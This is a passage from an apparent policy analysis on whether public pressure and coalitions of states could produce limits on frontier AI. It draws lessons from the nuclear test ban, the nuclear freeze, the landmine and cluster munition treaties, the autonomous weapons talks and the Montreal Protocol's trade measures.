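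Campaigners turned the worry into a simple demand to stop nuclear testing. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in January 1958. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957, and Women Strike for Peace held marches across the country in November 1961. By 1957 Gallup was finding that most Americans would support a halt to testing if every other country stopped too.

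Elections did little to help end nuclear testing. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost heavily. President Eisenhower worried more about America's reputation abroad, where the Soviet Union was winning credit by proposing a ban. The Soviet government announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, and by early November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing. This informal moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

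Negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. A small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The Kennedy administration wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and suspected that inspectors would spy. Other countries could detect tests in the air, in space or under water without sending inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned those tests in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

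Underground tests stayed legal partly because of problems with verification and partly because the American military wanted to keep developing weapons. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff an extensive underground programme to win their support. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Two of Kennedy's advisers gave the public much of the credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote that growing worldwide concern over fallout had produced it. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling. But people had been protesting for years before the treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Public concern therefore explains the treaty's focus on fallout better than its timing.

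Kennedy also influenced public opinion. In early August 1963, letters to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against the treaty. He worked with Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, on a campaign to support it, and by September pollsters found about 80 per cent in favour.

Most of the public pressure disappeared once the treaty removed the harm that people could see. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to join and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

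### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft built to carry them. That November, voters in western Massachusetts approved the idea, and many of the towns that supported it also chose Ronald Reagan for president.

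The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. On 12 June 1982, a crowd that some observers put at a million filled Central Park in New York. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that year, and nine approved it. Including local referendums, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the proposal.

Congress was more cautious. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Members could thus please both the campaigners and the defence industry. The Senate rejected the freeze in October by 58 votes to 40.

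The 1984 presidential election exposed the weakness of the nuclear freeze campaign. Polls regularly found that more than 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, also supported it and lost 49 of the 50 states. Most supporters of the freeze evidently cared more about other issues.

Historians disagree about how far the movement changed Reagan's policy. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest pushed the administration into arms talks sooner than it wanted. The timing fits, because Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, when the campaign was near its height. He had also begun saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that officials had feared the movement would weaken support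 in Congress for new weapons.

Others give more weight to Reagan himself. Paul Lettow (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in his Soviet policy to January 1984, after a series of war scares the previous autumn. Reagan did not sign a major arms treaty until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and the Freeze campaign was much smaller.

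The evidence for the freeze campaign's influence is strongest on the start of talks and on how Reagan spoke about nuclear war. There is much less evidence that it affected the terms he accepted, and the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze itself.

### What Americans want done about AI

A large majority of Americans say they are worried about AI, even though it has no equivalent of strontium-90 in milk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

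Roussel and colleagues treat such polls as a sign that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. The best test of that is to ask the same question repeatedly, as Quinnipiac has done. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. It was 53 per cent in September. Concern rose over the whole period, but the question was about daily life rather than catastrophe. In the September poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. A government could respond to the larger group with rules on misuse and do nothing about loss of control.

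Campaigners most often cite a figure from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents first read short descriptions of the technology, which probably made their answers better informed but less typical of what people ordinarily think.

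Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. He counted everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of the race, including people who might accept a race with more safeguards.

Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64 per cent figure, but that poll asked a different question, whether AI poses risks to humanity. In May 2023, 61 per cent of 4,415 American adults said it did. Someone can believe that and still want the United States to build superintelligence before China does.

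Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) illustrates this, although the institute favours regulation and recruited its 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. On 10–11 June it asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a ban on developing systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

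| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Most voters thus preferred a ban to doing nothing, but only a fifth preferred it to safety standards. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People can agree with a statement more easily than they can choose it over a milder policy, and the same caution applies to a September poll in which 68 per cent of voters backed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)).

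When Quinnipiac offered respondents four speeds of development, 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. A treaty that set common tests or a joint limit on the speed of development would therefore be closer to what most Americans say they want than a full pause would.

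Small changes in wording also affect poll results. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter, mentioning that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and 58 to 61 per cent supported the pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, showed people the letter and told them that "some" technology leaders had signed it. It estimated support at 51 per cent, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

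### When the rival might cheat

These questions mostly concern US domestic policy. A president negotiating with China would have to defend a harder choice, because voters would be accepting limits on their own country in return for promises from a government they distrust.

A survey by America's New Majority Project comes closest to testing this. Only 4 per cent of respondents had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points from when they were first asked, but 50 per cent still preferred limits on American development.

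Other pollsters have included the rivalry in their questions. A Fox News survey of registered voters found that 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*). *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 81 per cent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14 per cent did the reverse. But a question that sets "careful" against "rapid" makes caution sound sensible, and it does not test how people would react if they found out that China had kept going in secret.

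*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports their early survey experiment on the arms race. They gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different messages, then asked about investing in military AI and cooperating with China. Most of the messages barely changed people's views. The exception stressed the dangers of an arms race, and agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower among people who received it.

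Voters also judge a deal by who makes it. In an experiment published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that the public penalized leaders with a reputation as hawks less than doves for conciliation with a rival. If that holds for AI, Trump could win public support for a treaty with China more easily than a Democrat could.

The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating AI standards with allies and 26 per cent against, one of its weaker results for any kind of oversight. Support for a treaty with allies would not necessarily extend to a limit that includes China. Such a limit would probably need its own public campaign, as Kennedy's test ban treaty did.

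### Signatures, marches and votes

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

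It is unusual for Bannon and Rice to sign the same letter, and having both signatures makes it harder for either party to dismiss the issue as the other's. But signing a web page takes little effort, and the 134,015 people who signed worldwide are a tiny fraction of the number who signed the Japanese petitions of the 1950s. The statement also leaves out who would impose the prohibition and how anyone would check compliance.

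Street protests against frontier AI have been small. A few dozen people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a couple of hundred marched past the London offices of several AI companies in February 2026. Fatalism may be one reason for the low turnout, since a majority of respondents to the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway.

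Data centres have roused many more people. They are large, noisy and easy to find, and they affect electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit polls that over half of voters in the November 2026 midterms called them a major factor in their vote. Big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

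The industry tried to shape the result with super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Crypto and AI companies spent a combined $250 million. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the vote, the side the companies backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, which supports regulation, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against rules.

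The election results are good evidence that spending by AI groups could not win competitive seats in a bad year for Republicans, but weaker evidence that voters demanded limits on frontier AI. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed lost, but so did many other Republicans. Democrats took control of Congress, and CBS News (2026) identified economic issues as the main thing hurting Trump's party.

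A study published days before the vote found that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*), but voters had no obvious way to act on that view. In an AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither, while 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters who want an AI treaty can vote against Trump's party, but they have no guarantee that the Democrats will pursue one.

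Politicians can also satisfy anger about data centres without limiting frontier AI. They could make companies pay for their own power or build in remote places. In the AI Policy Institute survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative to a ban included safety and job protections. The partial nuclear test ban similarly eased public concern by moving explosions underground, while the arms race continued.

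Trump used softer language in Shenzhen sixteen days after the elections, but the two governments had planned the talks there before the vote. He still rejected global regulation, so any effect the voters had on his position was small.

### Pressure on one side only

Critics worry that public pressure would restrain only the United States, because American voters can remove a government that races to develop AI and Chinese voters cannot. In the two-state model, a fearful public could push Washington to pause alone while Beijing catches up. Beijing might also hold out in negotiations, expecting American voters to force Washington to make concessions and get nothing in return.

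The Soviet Union gave critics good reason to worry by encouraging peace campaigns in the West while suppressing independent ones at home. In 1982, when a small group in Moscow began calling for both sides to disarm, the authorities sent one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital.

The effect of public pressure depends heavily on what the public demands, though. The Freeze called on both superpowers to stop, and the Americans who told Gallup in 1957 that they favored ending nuclear tests wanted other countries to stop too. Pressure for a mutual limit does not commit a country to holding back alone, but it can still weaken a negotiator whose public is impatient for any deal.

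Authoritarian governments also care what foreigners think, up to a point. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 was partly a bid for world opinion, and it put real pressure on Washington. Three years later Khrushchev resumed testing on the day that leaders of non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade, so he was evidently willing to lose some of that goodwill. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, after finishing a last series of tests, but has not ratified it. Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that China signed largely to avoid being blamed for blocking the treaty, even though the ban limited its ability to improve its weapons.

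Evidence suggests that domestic pressure can also influence Chinese officials. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and mentioning possible collective action raised the rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. In late 2022, protests in several cities came shortly before the government abandoned its zero-COVID policy, though the policy was also expensive and failing by then.

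The same is unlikely to happen over frontier AI. People knew about their welfare payments and lockdowns from experience, but they would not notice any effect from a secret training run. Chinese censors also remove posts that might lead to street protests, though they allow a good deal of criticism.

The Chinese public may not want a slowdown. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Online panels in China over-represent educated people in cities, and a question about products is a poor guide to opinions on superintelligence. Still, Xi seems to face much less public demand for limits than an American president does.

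The asymmetry could even help produce a deal. If American voters would punish a president for breaking a pause, Beijing has more reason to believe an American promise to keep one. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. In the two-state model, a mildly worried state pauses only if it is very confident that its rival will too, so any visible reason for confidence helps. But Washington would get no such reassurance from the Chinese public and would have to rely on verification.

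## Coalitions that set a norm without the great powers

Governments that want limits on AI can write a strict treaty among themselves without waiting for the United States and China, and hope that it changes what those two countries feel able to do. States and campaign groups have tried this with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and are now considering it for autonomous weapons.

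### How a norm spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state. They describe a life cycle with three stages:

1. Emergence: committed campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments that an accepted practice is wrong.
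2. Cascade: once enough governments agree, others follow, largely because they want to look legitimate and be well thought of.
3. Internalisation: officials, soldiers and lawyers come to take the norm for granted, and hardly anyone still argues about it.

A cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Whether it starts also depends on which states have adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail at its purpose without that state. Britain and France both made landmines, so their support for a ban counted for more than support from a country that had never owned any. The United States and China are the two critical states for frontier AI, and they also have the most to give up.

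Richard Price's study of the landmine campaign, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), explains how people with no power to punish governments can still influence them. The campaigners published information about victims and built a network that linked groups in many countries with sympathetic officials. They also attached the new rule to one that armies already accepted, the ban on weapons that harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Price calls this grafting. They kept asking governments to justify their mines in public, until the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to keep the weapon.

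### The Mine Ban Treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In October 1992 six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They first had to work through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering.

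The CCW's members take decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Several military powers wanted to keep their mines. In May 1996, after three rounds of talks, the members agreed only on rules for using them, for example that mines must be detectable. Supporters of a ban then left the forum:

1. In October 1996, Canada hosted 50 governments that favoured a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back within 14 months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.
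2. In the first half of 1997, governments discussed an Austrian draft in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. To take full part in the final talks, a government had to endorse the aim of a complete ban.
3. In September 1997, negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, another for anti-tank systems that contain anti-personnel mines, and a delay. The others refused, and adopted the text without American support.
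4. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed in Ottawa.
5. On 1 March 1999 the treaty entered into force, after 40 states had ratified it.

Parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they cannot opt out of individual rules.

The campaigners had chosen a weapon that was relatively easy to argue against. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reviewed 26 conflicts and concluded that the harm the mines did far outweighed their limited military value. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Armies could also replace the mines with sensors, fences and weapons that a soldier sets off.

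### Effects on states that stayed out

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for decades it behaved rather like a party. Its forces used anti-personnel mines in the 1991 Gulf War and are known to have used them only once in the next three decades, in Afghanistan in 2002. Norway, Italy and Spain had the American military remove mines it stored on their territory. In 2014 President Obama gave up using the mines outside the Korean peninsula. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty created a standard by which others judge even countries that have not joined.

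Some of this restraint came before the treaty, though. Congress stopped American exports of the mines in 1992, when the campaign had barely begun. The policy has also changed with the president. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020 and Biden restored them in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. American officials have clearly felt the stigma but have not internalised the norm.

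Russia also stayed out, and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Several of its neighbours then decided they needed mines too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, which leaves about 160 parties. These governments kept to the norm only while doing so required little sacrifice. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, so fear of Russia doesn't fully explain the withdrawals.

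Diplomatic support for the treaty hardly changed. On 1 December 2025, with the withdrawals under way, the UN General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1 (Russia), with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these explode only when somebody picks them up. After the CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started a separate process on the Ottawa model. In July 2017, a conference set up by the General Assembly adopted the nuclear ban, with 122 states voting in favour and only the Netherlands against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

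| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Entered into force | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Parties | About 160 | About 110 | 74 (October 2025) |
| Owners that joined | Many, including Britain and France | Several, including Britain, France and Germany | None |
| Conduct of major owners outside | Long American restraint, heavy Russian use | Fewer American purchases, but transfers to Ukraine and heavy Russian use | All keep their arsenals, and most are modernising them |

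The cluster munitions treaty had some effect on American industry. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But from 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from its stocks, because it was short of ordinary shells. Lithuania left that treaty too, in March 2025.

Of the three treaties, the nuclear ban has done the least to change the conduct of the states it targeted. The General Assembly endorsed it in 2025 by 119 votes to 45, and the opponents included the nuclear powers and many allies that rely on their protection. Non-parties changed their behaviour less where the weapon mattered more to them, though three cases are too few to prove a rule.

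### Autonomous weapons

The closest case in AI is autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed them since 2014. In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 states called the resulting draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

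On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). American and Russian delegates had already removed or weakened many of its provisions, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on the issue every year since 2023.

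| First Committee vote | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | Completion of the CCW draft, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | A move to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

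The first count comes from the United Nations, the next two from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the last from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The full Assembly votes again after the committee. It approved the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024), and the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

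Support held up even as the resolutions became more demanding, but the critical states have not joined in. Russia voted against them in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and China abstained in 2023 and again in the full Assembly in 2025. The United States has moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. India, which voted against in 2023, neither opposed nor abstained in the 2025 Assembly vote.

The United States has changed its position on more than autonomous weapons. In 2025 it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it objected to a "global governance regime". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that it also called efforts to decide AI's future through the UN "a gross violation of national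 sovereignty". A frontier AI treaty negotiated at the UN would face the same objection.

The number of supporters also depends on what they have to commit to. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, which is two thirds of the UN's members and far above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold. At the CCW conference in November 2026, it counted 98 states that supported negotiating such an instrument or were open to it.

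### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested two years. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough.

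Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday the goal became a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law.
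4. Overnight this turned into an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "by consensus", including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected.
6. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group has until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters will have to pursue it elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that one diplomat told Reuters a protocol "remains a possibility". Autonomous weapons are between the first and second steps of the five-step scale,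 because governments are working on a text but have not agreed that it should become a treaty.

The night in Geneva shows how a consensus rule works in practice. The majority needed an agreement before the conference ended, but Russia and the United States were willing to leave without one. Each time they objected, the majority accepted a weaker text rather than end up with none. The two opponents could therefore weaken the agreement without persuading anyone or offering anything in return.

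A consensus rule can also protect a strict norm. In 2011 the United States and other owners of cluster munitions proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older models. About 50 states blocked it because it would have given legal cover to weapons that the 2008 treaty prohibits.

### What a change of forum would gain and lose

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have at least three ways around the veto. They could stay inside the CCW and use its Article 8, under which a majority of parties can call a negotiating conference open to all states. That takes 65 parties, and 66 have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But some of the 66 might hesitate to defy the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention,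 which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could argue that they can still veto the protocol when it comes up for adoption.

The second option is a General Assembly conference, as with the nuclear ban, and the third is a free-standing process like Canada's Ottawa process. In either, supporters could set voting rules that prevent a few states from weakening the text. They could also work faster, since the Ottawa process took 14 months and the CCW has already spent more than ten years on autonomous weapons.

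Major powers sometimes join a treaty even after its supporters move it to another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour and signed, though it never ratified, and China joined in 2020. This worked because the participation of the three blocking states mattered less than that of others, whereas the states blocking a treaty on autonomous weapons are the ones whose participation matters most.

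If a coalition left the forum, its main loss would be influence over the major military powers. The weak landmine rules of 1996 bind the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which joined the Mine Ban Treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major military powers would also lack their technical knowledge, and they could dismiss it as law made by other states. Still, a coalition gives up little by leaving a forum that was never going to produce useful rules. After the November conference, the case for leaving looks fairly strong.

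### When stigma works

Stigmatizing a weapon is most likely to work when it has low military value, its victims are easy to see, and armies have a cheap substitute. Landmines met all three conditions in 1997. Visible victims may be the least necessary of the three. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and Russia, China and eventually the United States accepted the ban. Armies gave up very little because they had many other ways to disable an enemy.

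Autonomous weapons fail the first condition. Radio jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot, but a drone that finds its own target can carry on. This makes autonomy more valuable in wars like the one between Russia and Ukraine, where a remotely piloted drone is a poor substitute. Autonomous weapons do have victims, and Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to them. But a person killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one killed by a piloted drone, so campaigners will find it harder to show that autonomy was to blame.

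A narrower rule might do better, such as the complete ban Stop Killer Robots wants on autonomous systems that target people. Armies could still keep systems that shoot down missiles or attack vehicles, which probably account for much of the military value. Such a ban would also be easy to add to the existing duty to spare civilians and soldiers who surrender.

Frontier AI is an even harder case. Governments value it for their economies as well as their armies, and those that expect the winner to gain a large advantage would see no substitute for developing it first. Loss of control over AI has not yet harmed people on the scale that landmines have, and the worst case would leave no time for a campaign. Existing models could provide many of the benefits, which helps the case for banning only superintelligence, but they will not satisfy a government that wants superiority over its rival.

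Another difference, which probably matters more, is that a ban on superintelligence does little good anywhere unless it binds the United States and China. A landmine treaty does some good in every country that obeys it, whatever Russia does, because people there live near fewer minefields.

Defenders of norm-building can answer by citing Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which argues that moral revulsion, as well as deterrence, has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. But that taboo applies only to use, and the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. If people could lose control of a superintelligence as soon as it exists, a norm that applied only to its use would come too late.

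A better reply is that frontier AI depends on people whom a norm can influence directly. Making landmines doesn't require rare talent, but AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who can refuse to do work they consider shameful. Investors can refuse too, and Textron's decision suggests that stigma can affect a company even if its government has not signed a treaty. The employees' letter on pacing automated AI research suggests that some staff would respond to such a norm. This pressure would be much weaker in China if its government treated superintelligence as a national project, and even in the United States, high pay and fear of China would weaken it.

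A coalition could also prepare for the United States or China to change its mind. Britain's draft treaty was ready when Nixon gave up biological weapons. A coalition could likewise work out definitions, inspection rules and a treaty text for AI before the leading states want them. For frontier AI, this seems more realistic than shaming either country into stopping.

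## Coalitions that make it costly to stay outside

Governments that have agreed on a limit can refuse to trade with the states outside it, as well as shame them. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that trade measures can make a treaty self-enforcing. Once enough states have joined, each of the others does better by joining too, so the members may never have to cut off trade with anyone.

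### How a treaty tips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model this with equal states that all trade with one another. Suppose there are ten. Joining the treaty costs a state 4, after counting what it gains from its own restraint. Members put up barriers against non-members, which retaliate, and each partner on the other side of the line costs a state 1. If k other states have joined, then:

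- joining costs 4 + (9 − k), because the state loses the partners that stayed out
- staying out costs k, because it loses the partners that joined

Joining is cheaper when k is above 6.5, so it pays once seven others are in.

| Others already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Join |
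| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

Two outcomes are therefore stable, one with no members and one with ten. If all ten join, nobody loses any trade.

More generally, with N states, a joining cost of J and a loss of L per partner, a state does better by joining when k is above (N − 1)/2 + J/(2L). If J were above 9 in this example, a state would rather lose every trading partner than join, so no coalition would be large enough to persuade it. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant may be in that position.

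Retaliation makes tipping much harder. When the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015, he assumed that outsiders would promise not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't credible. Suppose that outsiders in the ten-state example could not retaliate, and that each barrier lowered the outsider's payoff by 1.2 and raised that of the member imposing it by 0.2. Joining would then be worthwhile once three others had joined, instead of seven.

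Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea on groups of five students in Germany. In the harder version, joining was worthwhile only if all four others joined. When any single player could impose the trade link on the whole group, all 20 groups tried it at the first opportunity, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Another rule required four of the five to vote for the link, which then bound only those four. Groups were slower to try this, but three quarters eventually did, and they succeeded. A treaty is therefore safest if it binds nobody until it has enough members to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

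### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) states that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the members by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

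The treaty spread quickly. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments adopted the text the following September, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Entry into force required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified.

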